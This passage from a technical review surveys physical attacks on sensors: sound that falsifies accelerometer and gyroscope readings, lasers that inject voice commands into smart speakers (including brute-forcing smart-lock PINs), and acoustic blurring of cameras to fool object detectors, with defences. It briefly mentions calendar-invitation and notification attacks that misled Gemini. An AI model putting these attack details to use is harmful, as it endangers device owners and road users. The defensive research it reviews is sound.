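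The second target was a toy car that the user steers by tilting a phone, in this case a Samsung Galaxy S5. The phone's accelerometer measures the tilt from the direction of gravity. The app drives the car forwards when the phone lies flat, reverses it when the phone is upright, and stops it at an angle in between. The team stood the phone upright and played a specially prepared audio file through its own speaker. The sound changed the accelerometer's reading, so the car drove forwards, stopped and reversed while the phone stayed still.

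Android normally keeps apps separate, so a music player should not be able to control another app's steering. Here the music player's sound affected the other app through the accelerometer, a path the operating system does not restrict. But the setup favoured the attacker, because the phone was in a known position, the team had already loaded the file, and the speaker was a fixed part of the same device.

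The experiment also suggests that how well a casing protects a sensor depends heavily on the product. The accelerometer in the Galaxy S5 gave false readings of up to 1.9 g when the team tested it on its own and up to 2 g inside that phone. Inside a Galaxy Note 3, the same accelerometer model gave only 0.4 g. The resonant frequency hardly changed in either phone, so an attacker could still find it.

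### Why sampling defences stop only one attack

The most direct remedy is to change the hardware, but each change has a drawback. A lower filter cutoff blocks the tone but reduces the range of real vibrations the accelerometer can measure. Stiffer springs move the resonant frequency up and further from the cutoff, but they reduce sensitivity because the mass moves less for a given acceleration. An amplifier with a wider range uses more power and takes up more of the chip. Sound-absorbing foam works against both attacks but needs space that small devices lack.

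For devices already in use, Trippel and colleagues proposed two changes to how software samples the signal. One, randomised sampling, adds a random delay of up to one cycle of the resonant tone before each sample, which is at most 0.3 milliseconds for a 3,300 Hz tone. The samples then fall on the troughs of the false wave as often as on the peaks, so a moving average cancels the wave out. The true acceleration changes too slowly for such a short delay to matter.

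Out-of-phase sampling takes two samples half a cycle apart and averages them. Half a cycle later, the false wave has the opposite value:

cos(2πFₐt + φ + π) = −cos(2πFₐt + φ)

If the true acceleration is 1 g and the sound adds 0.4 g to the first sample, it subtracts 0.4 g from the second. The samples are 1.4 g and 0.6 g, which average 1 g. In tests on two analog accelerometers, both methods weakened a false signal that the team had injected through output biasing.

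Neither method stops output control, because both work only if the false signal is still oscillating when it reaches the digitiser. In output control, the amplifier has already turned the vibration into an offset, and the filter has removed the remaining oscillation. If the true reading is 1 g and the offset is 0.4 g, every sample reads 1.4 g no matter when the software takes it, and so does the average.

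The two methods also protect fewer devices than the paper's conclusion implies. Trippel and colleagues conclude that the methods can protect every accelerometer vulnerable to output biasing. But the software has to control when each sample is taken, which they say requires an analog sensor and a digitiser that software can trigger. Only three of their 20 models were analog. Also, 11 of the 15 models vulnerable to output biasing were vulnerable to output control, so an attacker could switch to that instead.

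### Taking control of finished devices

In *Injected and Delivered* (2018), Tu, Lin and colleagues doubted that output biasing would work against finished products. Trippel and colleagues had tested it on exposed chips connected to a circuit board, where they could access the sensor's output and sampling process. An attacker outside a sealed device would not have that access.

Sampling rates also drift, and aliasing magnifies the effect. If a tone completes about n cycles between samples, a small change in the sampling rate shifts the false signal's frequency by n times as much. In the 3,300 Hz example, n is 22. If the rate rises from 150 to 150.01 samples a second, the steady offset becomes a 0.22 Hz wave, which swings from peak to trough in just over two seconds. Gyroscopes resonate at higher frequencies, so drift affects them more. At 20,000 Hz and 200 samples a second, the same change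 in rate produces a 1 Hz wave.

Tu and colleagues used the slow wave instead of trying to hold the reading steady. A device calculates its heading by adding up its gyroscope's readings over time. Over a full cycle of the false wave, the positive and negative halves cancel, and the calculated heading returns to where it started. But if the sound plays only during the positive half, the calculated heading keeps turning in one direction, at an average rate of A/π for a wave with a peak of A.

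They doubled that to 2A/π by alternating between two tones, one just below and one just above an exact multiple of the sampling rate. Switching tones reverses the direction of the false wave, so a wave that is about to become negative rises again instead. The attacker cannot see the gyroscope's output, so they time the switches by watching the device respond, for example when a motor speeds up or slows down. By changing only the loudness, the team made the gyroscope of a motionless iPhone 5 report nearly three full turns in 25 seconds.

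Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices that Tu and colleagues tested. The team could control 17 of them, had very limited control of two, and could only disrupt the other four. The 17 included all six smartphones and both handheld camera stabilisers. (Later researchers used sound against the stabilisation inside cameras to blur their images.) On a Huawei phone, an app played ultrasound through the phone's own speaker and timed its tones by reading the gyroscope, which required no permission. The app rotated the orientation in Google Maps by more than a full turn in about half a minute. The team warned that such errors would cause more trouble where GPS coverage is poor, because the device would have less information to correct them.

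Self-balancing scooters were the closest thing to passenger vehicles in the study. The team controlled the direction and speed of the motors on two models, but with the wheels off the ground and nobody riding. A rider's movements might counteract the attack, and a moving target would be harder to follow. None of the 25 devices responded from more than 7.8 metres away, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could control a device only at a half or a third of its maximum response distance.

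None of these experiments involved a road car. A car's body would probably weaken the sound, as the Galaxy Note 3's casing did, and the car's software could compare the inertial readings with GPS.

### Why a resonating drone does not always fall

In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) re-examined the assumption that resonance alone makes a drone crash. They found that six gyroscope models still resonated, producing false rotation rates of about 23 to 144 degrees a second. Two of the six were InvenSense parts that also contain accelerometers. Son and colleagues had already found resonance in the gyroscopes of these parts, and Trippel and colleagues had found it in the accelerometers.

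Jeong and colleagues fed false signals of this kind into a simulation of a drone running PX4, a widely used open-source flight system. When the simulation ran entirely in software, the drone usually stayed in the air, even with a false rotation signal that peaked at about 230 degrees a second. When they ran the same flight software on a real flight-control board connected to the simulator, the drone crashed every time.

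Uneven timing between samples let a false signal reach the drone's controls. At a steady 250 samples a second, a 5,100 Hz vibration produces a false signal of 100 Hz. This should have no effect, because the flight software's digital filter removes anything above 30 Hz and the controls respond only to signals below about 5 Hz. On the real board, however, the interval between samples varied by around 457 microseconds (one standard deviation). One cycle of the vibration lasts only 196 microseconds, so successive samples could fall almost anywhere in the cycle. This spread the false signal across all frequencies from 0 to 125 Hz, and the low-frequency part passed through the filter to the controls.

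This is a problem for randomised sampling, which deliberately makes the timing irregular. Jeong and colleagues argue that it may stop an attacker from choosing a reading but makes a drone easier to crash. Tu and colleagues had already objected that both of the Michigan team's sampling methods could make measurements less accurate, and that small errors could build up over time. They suggested changing the sampling rate so that the attacker could not predict the false signal's frequency, but did not test this.

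Jeong and colleagues instead tried to recover the true readings after the attack had corrupted them. Their prototype, UnRocker, treats the scattered signal as noise and uses a neural network to remove it, without relying on any other sensor. This matters because they assume an attacker can disrupt every inertial sensor on the drone at once. They reported that it worked in experiments that included physical sensors.

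## Laser light that microphones hear as speech

A MEMS microphone, like a MEMS accelerometer, uses a chip to convert the movement of a tiny part into a voltage. In the microphone, that part is a diaphragm, a membrane about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Sound enters through a small hole and moves the diaphragm, and speech-recognition software interprets the resulting voltage.

Attackers had already hidden spoken commands in ultrasound, but most of these attacks worked only from less than two metres away. An array of 61 speakers extended the range to 7.6 metres in open space, but windows reduced it. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reported attacks from more than 100 metres away that used light instead of sound. The first author, Takeshi Sugawara, worked at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, and his four co-authors, Benjamin Cyr, Sara Rampazzi,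 Daniel Genkin and Kevin Fu, were at Michigan.

### From brightness to voltage

A sound recording is a wave m(t) that swings between −1 and 1. The team made a laser's power follow that wave. Because light cannot have negative power, the laser shone at a steady level P₀ and the recording raised and lowered it:

P(t) = P₀ + P₁·m(t), with P₁ no larger than P₀

When the team aimed this beam at the hole in a microphone, the output voltage followed m(t). A laser that flickered 1,000 times a second produced a clean 1,000 Hz wave, and the signal grew in proportion to the swing in brightness. The microphone responded at every frequency people can hear, so an attacker could in principle inject any sound. The radio attack in *Ghost Talk* needed a nonlinear amplifier to recover the voice from a fast carrier wave. The light attack doesn't need this step because the microphone responds to the beam's power,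 which already follows the voice's waveform.

As in other transduction attacks, the software cannot identify what produced the voltage. Laser-injected speech has too much bass and lacks room echo, but the assistants the team tested still accepted it.

### Power and distance

Sugawara and colleagues tested 17 devices that used Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal. They injected four commands, which asked for the time, set the volume to zero, ordered a laser pointer and opened a garage door. An attack counted as a success only if the device recognised all four commands correctly three times in a row.

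The researchers first measured the minimum laser power needed for the attack to work from 30 cm away, using motorised mirrors to aim the beam. They then aimed by hand along a 50-metre corridor with a 60-milliwatt laser, and along a 110-metre corridor with a 5-milliwatt one. Five milliwatts is the US legal limit for a consumer laser pointer. In the selected results, a plus sign means that the attack still worked at the end of the corridor.

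| Device | Least power at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home (speaker) | 0.5 mW | 110 m+ | 50 m+ |
| Echo Plus, 1st generation (speaker) | 2.4 mW | 110 m+ | 50 m+ |
| EcoBee 4 (thermostat) | 1.7 mW | 70 m | 50 m+ |
| Echo Dot, 3rd generation (speaker) | 9 mW | not tested | 50 m+ |
| Google Home Mini (speaker) | 16 mW | not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | not tested | 10 m |
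| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | not tested | 5 m |

All 17 devices were vulnerable, but only five responded to a 5-milliwatt beam. Phones and tablets needed much more power than the most sensitive speakers. The power needed also depended on the recognition software. Facebook's Portal Mini responded to 1 milliwatt when the command began with "Alexa" but needed 6 milliwatts when it began with "Hey Portal", although the laser was aimed at the same microphone.

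Success fell off quickly beyond a device's range. The Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres and none at 27.

In the corridor tests, the microphones faced the beam, a setup Sugawara and colleagues call artificial for speakers whose microphones point upwards. For a more realistic test, they stood a Google Home upright behind a closed, double-glazed fourth-floor window and aimed a 5-milliwatt laser at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. The beam came down through the glass at about 22 degrees and injected the command, although wind made it wobble. The glass reflected little of the light and did not visibly distort the signal, so closed windows are a much weaker barrier to this attack than to ultrasound.

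### Voice checks, PINs and linked cars

The effect of an injected command depends on what the assistant lets a stranger do. Smart speakers at the time had speaker recognition switched off by default, and the feature mainly served to personalise answers. Even with it on, Google Home and Alexa speakers let an unknown voice unlock doors, though they refused to let it make purchases.

Phones and tablets did check the owner's voice by default, but the team found that Apple's and Google's assistants checked only the wake word, such as "Hey Siri". A phone trained on a woman's voice accepted her wake word followed by a command in a man's voice, so an attacker would need only a single recording of the owner's wake word. Even that might be unnecessary, because the team tried an online text-to-speech service with 18 English voices and found one that passed as the woman on each of the four phones and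 tablets. The team tested only one person's voice, so the results show that the check can fail but not how often.

Some commands required a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before it required the phone app, while Google Assistant left the rules to the makers of the connected products. The August Smart Lock Pro accepted PINs as short as one digit and set no limit on wrong guesses. The team wrote a program that unlocked the door by trying four-digit codes in a synthetic voice. At about 13 seconds a guess, trying all 10,000 codes takes 36 hours, and trying all three-digit codes takes 3.6 hours. A resident at home might well notice a speaker rejecting codes for hours, but an attacker could first turn the volume down by voice, in some cases to zero. A garage-door opener linked to the assistant often needed no PIN at all.

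The attack could also reach cars that their owners had linked to a voice assistant. With a Tesla Model S and an unofficial add-on, the team could find the car, unlock its doors and boot, and control charging and heating by voice without a PIN. Ford's own service required a PIN to unlock or start the car but did not limit the number of guesses. Sugawara and colleagues' abstract gives Tesla and Ford as examples of cars an attacker could unlock and start, but in their detailed results they could not start the Tesla without the key nearby, and the Ford's engine stopped as soon as someone shifted it out of "Park". These attacks went through the owner's account and did not involve the sensors the car uses to drive.

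### What the light does inside the microphone

In November 2020, a year after the team made its research public, it still did not know the physical reason microphones respond to laser light, according to Dark Reading's *Alexa, Disarm the Victim's Home Security System* (2020). It had two possible explanations. In the photoelectric effect, light frees electric charges in the microphone's chip, which processes the resulting current as if it were a signal from the diaphragm. In the photoacoustic effect, light heats the diaphragm and makes it move.

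Sugawara and colleagues opened a microphone and found evidence that light affected both its chip and its diaphragm. Light on the chip gave the strongest signal, and less than 0.1 milliwatts saturated the output. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped this, but the microphone still responded when the beam hit the diaphragm.

Many makers already coat the chip in epoxy. In *Why Lasers Inject Perceived Sound Into MEMS Microphones*, Cyr, Sugawara and Fu tested four models with this coating in 2021 and could inject signals into all of them. When they placed the microphones in a vacuum chamber and pumped out most of the air, the signal weakened in three models. A current in the chip would not depend on air, so they concluded that the photoacoustic effect was dominant.

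Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*, measured the effects separately in eight models. They describe the output voltage as a sum:

V ≈ G₁·(w₁ + w₂) + G₂·I

Here w₁ is how far the diaphragm bends because its materials expand unequally as it warms. The diaphragm also warms the air behind it, and w₂ is how far the expanding air pushes the diaphragm. I is the current that light produces in the chip, and G₁ and G₂ convert movement and current into voltage.

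The researchers isolated the terms by changing the laser's wavelength and the air pressure. Silicon releases charges only if a photon carries at least 1.12 electronvolts, and photons with wavelengths above about 1,100 nanometres carry less than that. A 1,470-nanometre laser therefore heats the microphone without producing a current, so I is zero. Pumping out nine-tenths of the air then removes most of w₂ and leaves mainly w₁. Letting the air back in restores w₂, and switching to a shorter wavelength then restores I.

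The main source of the signal depended on the colour of the light. With a blue laser, heating produced nearly all of the signal, and the expanding air was the main contributor in seven of the eight models. With near-infrared light at 904 nanometres, the current in the chip dominated in six models and was 2 to 100 times stronger than the heating signal. Infrared light passes through a thin silicon diaphragm and reaches the chip, and the epoxy did not block it well enough. In two models, the team had to reduce the infrared power because the beam temporarily disabled the microphone. The researchers in the original study had compared only red and blue light when they characterised the effect, and had concluded that colour mattered little.

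The model also explains the excess bass. When the brightness changes slowly, the diaphragm has longer to warm and cool in each cycle, so its temperature swing is inversely proportional to the frequency. At equal laser power, a 200 Hz tone produces a temperature swing ten times as large as a 2,000 Hz tone does.

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had rejected the photoelectric explanation in *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*. They shone the same laser signal at a microphone and at a photodiode, a component that turns light into current, and saw two different waveforms. This is weak evidence, because a current inside the microphone passes through its own circuits and need not resemble a photodiode's output. Changing the wavelength, as Cyr and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

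Cyr and colleagues also suggest, but have not demonstrated, that accelerometers and gyroscopes may be vulnerable to lasers. The moving parts of these sensors sit in a sealed pocket of gas, and a laser might create a pressure signal by heating the package from outside.

### Devices that listen with several microphones

A voice reaches all of a smart speaker's microphones, while a narrow laser beam hits only one. Every device in the 2020 study had several microphones but carried out commands that only one had received. Sugawara and colleagues suggested that makers compare the microphones and ignore any command that only one picked up. They also pointed out that a beam wide enough to hit every microphone could get around this defence. Their modified laser-powered flashlight, whose beam covered a whole Google Home, injected commands from about 10 metres without precise aim.

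Shi and colleagues found that a wide beam was not enough to wake newer devices that combine signals from several microphones. They tested 29 models, including the iPhone 15 and the Tesla Model Y, and 18 responded only when lasers hit several microphones at once. On one speaker with six microphones, hitting any five was enough. Hitting four worked if they were next to each other, but hitting four scattered ones woke the speaker without getting a command through. Manufacturers combine microphones to pick up distant speech and reduce noise, so the protection against lasers may be partly a side effect.

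Some systems also work out where a voice comes from. Sound takes up to 0.3 milliseconds longer to reach a microphone 10 cm further away, and a car can use this difference to accept certain commands only from the front seats. Light travels 10 cm in a third of a nanosecond, so laser signals sent at the same time arrive almost simultaneously and do not seem to come from any seat. But an attacker with a separate laser for each microphone can add the missing delay. Shi and colleagues did this to a Tesla Model Y from outside the car, and the car obeyed a command to open a window. Unlike the 2020 car tests, this attack targeted the car's own microphones.

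The extra microphones still made the attack much harder. It took over 400 milliwatts of laser power, at least 80 times the legal limit for a laser pointer, and each beam had to hit its own microphone. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a shorter range than in the 2020 study. Their drone-mounted lasers worked against a speaker indoors from about 2.5 metres.

Three of the devices that needed this much power had also been in the 2020 study, and Shi and colleagues infer that makers had strengthened them since. The comparison can't establish this, because the two teams used different lasers and encoded the sound differently.

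### Blocking the light or recognising it

The simplest defence is to keep light away from the diaphragm. Sound bends around barriers, so a plate or a bend in the channel can block a laser beam while letting sound through, though it usually weakens the sound too. Some phones that Shi and colleagues tested already had an L-shaped channel, but the attack still worked, perhaps because light reflected off the walls or because the laser heated the walls and made them produce sound. The researchers therefore recommend combining the bend with light-absorbing walls and a coloured filter.

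Whether a filter works depends on the laser's wavelength. In Shi and colleagues' tests with a blue laser, green and brown plastic plates 2.5 mm thick stopped the attack, while blue and purple plates did not. Clear plastic did not stop it even at 23.5 mm. A filter chosen to block blue light might let infrared through, which Cyr and colleagues found especially effective against the chip.

*MetaGuardian* (2025) describes an add-on for voice assistants that, in tests, blocked all the light from a 60-milliwatt laser at five angles. That power matches the strongest laser in the main 2020 tests but is well below what Shi and colleagues used. The Light Commands website warns that an attacker can raise the power to compensate for a cover, or even burn through it.

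Software can check for the excess bass instead. For *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023), Ali, Khuttan and colleagues at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus recorded 19 people speaking five commands to a Google smart speaker, then injected the same recordings by laser. A classifier trained on how the sound's energy varied across frequency bands identified 98% to 100% of the 190 recordings correctly. Accuracy fell to about 80% on one-second pieces, which matters if an attacker splices a laser command into ordinary speech. The dataset came from a single laser setup and one type of speaker, and an infrared beam that acts mainly on the chip might leave a different trace.

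An assistant could also ask a random question before it carries out a sensitive command. This works if the attacker cannot hear the question, which is likely when they are far away behind a closed window, but it makes the assistant slower to use. The assistant could also check for signs that a living person is speaking. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) notes that several such methods need the user to wear a device or install extra sensors.

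### What an attacker needs, and the assistants of 2025 and 2026

An attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, a well-focused beam and good aim. In their Black Hat talk *Light Commands* (2020), the researchers also listed background noise, audio quality and limited feedback from the device as obstacles. An attacker can use a telescope to watch a speaker's lights, which usually show whether it has accepted a command. A speaker on a windowsill is a much easier target than a phone, which moves around and needs a stronger beam. The project's website reported no sign of malicious use.

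The findings on default settings, voice checks and PINs date from 2019 and 2020, and makers may have changed these features since. Shi and colleagues' 2024 study appears to be the latest published laser test on a wide range of finished products. *Cross Medium Injection Exploiting Laser Signals to Manipulate Voice Controlled IoT Devices*, a 2025 CanSecWest talk, covered the same attack. No published work appears to have repeated the laser tests on the assistants of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how they would respond.

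Recent attacks on assistants have used text, which needs no line of sight. SafeBreach, a security company, found that a malicious calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant control home appliances. SecurityWeek reported that SafeBreach later misled Gemini through notifications from apps such as WhatsApp, and that Google patched this flaw in November 2025.

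## Sound that blurs stabilised cameras

Many cameras contain inertial sensors. In a phone, an accelerometer and gyroscope measure hand shake so that an image stabiliser can cancel it. Sound can move the tiny masses inside these sensors, making the stabiliser correct for movement that never happened and blur the image. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to make object detectors miss cars and report trucks that were not there. Zhejiang University led the work, with six of the seven authors from its Ubiquitous System Security Lab and the seventh, Kevin Fu, from Michigan.

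### How a still camera takes a blurred picture

Anything that moves across a camera's image during an exposure blurs. Optical stabilisers reduce this blur by shifting the lens or the image sensor. Mechanical stabilisers, such as the motorised gimbal under a drone, turn the whole camera, and electronic ones correct the picture in software. All three need an estimate of the camera's motion, which commonly comes from inertial sensors.

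Suppose a camera is still, but a tone makes its gyroscope register a clockwise turn. The stabiliser compensates with an anticlockwise one, which blurs the picture along a path that depends on the false reading. The image sensor works correctly, so this is a transduction attack on the gyroscope.

If the camera is moving, the stabiliser still cancels the true motion, and only the false motion remains as blur. Ji and colleagues therefore expected the attack to work in a moving car.

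Their model uses four false readings: sideways, vertical and forward acceleration, and roll, which is rotation about the direction in which the camera points. For a false sideways acceleration a, the stabiliser moves the camera by ½aT² during an exposure of length T. An object at distance D then shifts across the image by

L = (f/D) · ½aT²

where f is the focal length. Vertical acceleration works in the same way, while forward acceleration smears each point towards or away from the centre of the image. A false roll at rate ω smears a point at distance r from the centre of rotation along an arc of length r·ω·T.

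By these formulas, false rotation blurs a distant object much more than false acceleration does, unless the stabiliser carries speed over from one exposure to the next. With an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, a false roll of 0.5 radians a second smears a point 500 pixels from the centre by 5 pixels, however far away the object is. A false acceleration of 1 g moves the camera by only 2 millimetres in that time, which shifts an object 10 metres away by about a quarter of a pixel at a focal length equivalent to 1,400 pixels.

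The blurred image B is the average of many displaced copies of the clear image X:

B(i, j) = 1/(n+1) · Σₖ X(i + uₖ, j + vₖ)

Here uₖ and vₖ are the displacements of the pixel at row i and column j at each of n+1 instants during the exposure.

Averaging pixels in this way changes the outlines and colours that a detector relies on. In a preliminary test, the team applied Photoshop blurs to road images and ran the detector YOLO V3 on them. Its confidence that one picture contained a car fell from 0.997 to 0.919 with a slight horizontal blur, and with a medium blur it detected nothing. It labelled another car a bus with 0.99 confidence after a slight vertical blur. Some blurs made it detect a person or a boat where it had previously found nothing.

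### Searching for a movement instead of a pixel pattern

A colour image of 1,080 by 720 pixels contains more than two million numbers, and a pixel perturbation can change any of them. The attacker in Ji and colleagues' work chooses only four numbers, the false sensor readings. In Carlini and Wagner's formulation, this shrinks the set X of permitted inputs to the images that the stabiliser could produce from the original scene.

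The attack is black-box, and the attacker sees only the detector's labels and confidence scores. To hide an object, the search looks for readings that minimise

w₁ · S_box · S_class + w₂ · ‖Δ‖

S_box and S_class are the detector's confidence in the object's location and class. The detector reports an object only if their product exceeds a threshold, so lowering the product below that threshold hides the object. The second term keeps Δ, the change in the image, small so that the sound doesn't need to affect the sensors as much. The weights w₁ and w₂ balance these two aims, and upper limits on the sensor readings represent how strongly sound can affect the sensors.

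To create an object, the search raises the confidence in a chosen class and penalises overlap with objects already in the picture. To alter an object, it rewards overlap with the original, so that the new label replaces the old one.

To search with those outputs alone, the team used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the score statistically from the settings tried so far and uses that estimate to choose the next one. The search runs on simulated blurs. Once it has found suitable readings, the attacker produces them with Trippel and colleagues' output biasing method, without editing the image file.

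### Results on simulated blur

The team used the model to blur 200 images from each of two public driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI. It tested YOLO V3, V4 and V5, Faster R-CNN, and the camera detector in Baidu Apollo. It counted six classes as relevant to driving: person, car, truck, bus, traffic light and stop sign. The ranges below cover both datasets and all the detectors, except that the two rows marked with an asterisk exclude Apollo, which rarely outputs other classes.

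| Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hide a chosen object | 100% |
| Create any object | 69.5–97.9% |
| Create an object of any relevant class* | 68.5–96.9% |
| Create an object of one chosen class | 16.6–46.2% |
| Alter an object into any other class | 67.0–99.6% |
| Alter a relevant object into an irrelevant one, or the reverse* | 82.2–98.2% |
| Alter an object into one chosen relevant class | 16.6–34.1% |

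Hiding an object is the easiest goal because any blur that destroys enough detail will work. Ji and colleagues did not compare their optimised blurs with random ones of the same strength, so the 100% figure doesn't show how much the optimisation contributed.

How often the attack created an object depended heavily on the object's class. Cars appeared in 57.5% to 90.5% of attempts, but stop signs in only 0.5% to 16.5%. In Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine*, Fu described the attack as creating "false coherent realities" and gave the example of a stop sign that isn't there, which was one of the least likely results in the simulations.

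### A phone in a moving car

For the physical test, the team mounted a Samsung S20 phone in an Audi Q3 to stand in for the car's camera. The phone has both optical and electronic stabilisation. Inside the car, the team aimed an ultrasonic speaker at the phone from about 10 centimetres away, with 8 to 10 watts of power. They drove at 20 to 30 km/h through four kinds of scene and tried each goal once per kind of scene.

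In each attempt, the team photographed the clear scene and sent the picture to a server, which calculated the readings to inject. Once the sound was stable, the phone recorded five seconds of video (150 frames), on which the researchers later ran Faster R-CNN. The success rate is the share of frames in which the detector made the intended error.

| Scene | Hide | Create | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|
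| City lane | person, 98.1% | truck, 17.1% | car to bus, 81.4% |
| City crossroad | car, 100% | bus, 75.7% | car to boat, 54.4% |
| Tunnel | car, 100% | truck, 43.9% | traffic light to person, 15.0% |
| Campus road | car, 95.2% | person, 37.9% | car to person, 21.7% |
| Average | 98.3% | 43.7% | 43.1% |

Each average therefore comes from four short videos. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 1,800 frames count as far fewer than 1,800 independent trials. The 98.3% figure is therefore not the chance that an attack on a passing car would succeed. The team tested Apollo's detector only on simulated blur, and no vehicle braked or steered in response to an error.

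The speaker's position also favoured the attacker. Ji and colleagues' threat model includes roadside speakers, but they reported that 10 watts could produce a chosen gyroscope reading from only 1.1 metres away. To calculate the blur, an attacker outside the car would also need a picture close to the camera's view, which changes as the car moves.

### Physics joined to machine learning

Ji and colleagues proposed a wider class of attacks called AMpLe, for "injecting physics into Adversarial Machine Learning". An AMpLe attack exploits a physical weakness in the hardware together with a weakness in the learned model. They expected later AMpLe attacks to use lasers, radio, magnetic fields or heat instead of sound.

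The definition separates Poltergeist from attacks that exploit only one of the two weaknesses. Stickers on a stop sign exploit only the model, and the Light Commands laser exploits only the microphone. In Poltergeist, the false gyroscope reading helps the attacker only because the detector misjudges the resulting blur.

The paper presents Poltergeist as the first attack of its class, but that is debatable because Cao and colleagues had already combined LiDAR spoofing with optimised false points in 2019.

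*Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a journal version, added two lane detectors, UFLD and LaneAF, and reported that the attack also worked against them. Lane detectors find the markings that a car follows, so their errors could affect steering.

### Which blurs can sound produce?

The 2021 search treated the false readings as four independent controls. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *TPatch* that the readings aren't independent in real sensors. Two of a gyroscope's axes can share a resonant frequency, so a tone that changes the reading on one also changes the reading on the other, and some of the blurs that the search finds are impossible to produce. Drift in the timing between the tone and the sensor also disrupts the attack over consecutive frames.

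This team, from Zhejiang and Tsinghua universities, reversed the procedure. It first measured which blurs sound could easily cause, then designed a printed patch that is harmless in a clear picture but misleads a detector when blurred in one of those ways. To deal with drift, it tuned the tone so that the false motion completed one full cycle in each exposure. The smear then covers the same path no matter when the exposure begins.

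An ordinary adversarial patch affects every passing car, but this one affects only a car the attacker targets with sound. Unlike Poltergeist, the attack requires a detector similar to the victim's to design the patch. Zhu and colleagues tested it with a smartphone on the front of a small research vehicle, playing sound from inside the vehicle, from a following vehicle and from the roadside. The longest range was about 6 metres. Hiding succeeded in 100% of frames and creating in 86.4%, measured generously over the best run of 150 consecutive frames in each test.

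### Drones, lasers and audible tones

Drones are a more natural target, because many carry a camera on a stabilised gimbal. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from Northeastern, Michigan and Boeing, Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) produced the sound with a pulsed laser. Each pulse heats a small spot enough to make a pressure wave, so a beam pulsing at the gyroscope's resonant frequency creates a tone at the target. The laser strongly disturbed a bare gyroscope, but it blurred a drone's video only when the team focused it directly on the drone's body through a lens with a 7-centimetre focal length. The hoped-for long-distance attack remains untested.

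In *Banshee* (2026), Li, Brewington and colleagues at Michigan and the University of Arizona, including Michigan's Z. Morley Mao, used sound to turn a drone's camera away from the person it was following. A tracker predicts where its target will appear in the next frame and searches near that spot. If the gimbal suddenly swings, another person may appear there instead, and the tracker follows them, so the attack doesn't depend on blur. The attacker watches the gimbal and inverts the tone whenever it starts to turn the wrong way, which overcomes the drift that limited earlier attacks.

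In simulation, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. For flight tests, the team attached a vibrating device to a commercial drone's gimbal. The drone's built-in tracker switched to the wrong target in 60% of trials and lost its target in another 20%. Sound through the air also worked, but in that test the drone was on a bench with the speaker about 10 centimetres below the gimbal. More advanced trackers did no better. Those that matched the target's appearance held on to the wrong person more often, while simpler ones sometimes lost track altogether.

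*Giving AI a Headache*, a June 2026 study from Los Alamos National Laboratory by Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, tested much lower frequencies. The researchers fixed a webcam to a speaker, pointed the webcam at a monitor showing 100 photographs and played tones of up to 200 Hz. The detection rate of YOLO11, a newer detector, fell by nearly 10% at 20–30 Hz and 155–180 Hz.

This webcam had no stabiliser. The researchers think the sound shook its light autofocus lens. If so, the attack differs from Poltergeist, because no sensor gave a false movement reading and even a perfect image sensor behind the shaking lens would record a blur. They argue that low tones could work from further away because they weaken less in air and bend around obstacles, but the experiment could not test this because the camera was bolted to the speaker.

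### Defences, and whether cars are exposed

Besides the shielding and filtering that earlier studies had proposed for inertial sensors, Ji and colleagues suggested using a microphone to detect suspicious tones. They also proposed removing blur with software before detection, which would slow processing, or training detectors on blurred images, which would make them less accurate on other images. They did not test any of these defences. Li and colleagues found in simulation that raising the camera's frame rate from 30 to 60 frames per second made their tracking attack less effective, because the view moves less between frames. They also suggested comparing the motion visible in the video with the gyroscope's readings, though an attacker might falsify both.

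*AD²* (2026) describes another defence, a neural network that detects images distorted by sound or electromagnetic signals. In CARLA, a driving simulator, such distortions seriously degraded automated driving even when they affected only some frames, and the network detected them effectively. The attackers in the study did not know about the detector, and it has not been tested with real sound or on a real vehicle.

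Later studies often simulate the sound's effects in software. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) uses simulated camera vibration against systems that track several objects, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies Poltergeist-style blurs to systems that combine cameras with radar. This is an easy way to find weaknesses, but it changes the digital image directly, and some of these blurs may be impossible to produce with sound because, as Zhu and colleagues found, the gyroscope's axes are linked.

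For cars, the biggest uncertainty is whether their cameras have stabilisers that rely on inertial sensors. Ji and colleagues wrote that autonomous vehicles commonly use such stabilisers, but they cited a Honeywell page on inertial measurement units, which vehicles use for navigation regardless of their cameras. They had not attacked the built-in camera of any autonomous vehicle, and they acknowledged in their conclusion that "it's not clear what products today are at risk". Zhu and colleagues' research vehicle did not settle the question, because its camera was also a phone.

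## Fake LiDAR points and the Baidu Apollo detector

Shin, Kim and colleagues wrote in *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017) that almost all autonomous vehicles except Tesla's had LiDAR. Cao and colleagues tried to make the LiDAR software in Baidu Apollo detect an obstacle about five metres ahead on an empty road. They describe their work as the first security study of LiDAR-based perception in autonomous vehicles.

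The team took its method of injecting false laser echoes from two earlier groups. Its own contribution was to show that injecting the echoes was not enough to fool Apollo, and to work out which echoes would.

### Timing a false echo

If an echo returns a time Δt after the LiDAR fires a pulse, the LiDAR calculates the distance as

l = c·Δt/2

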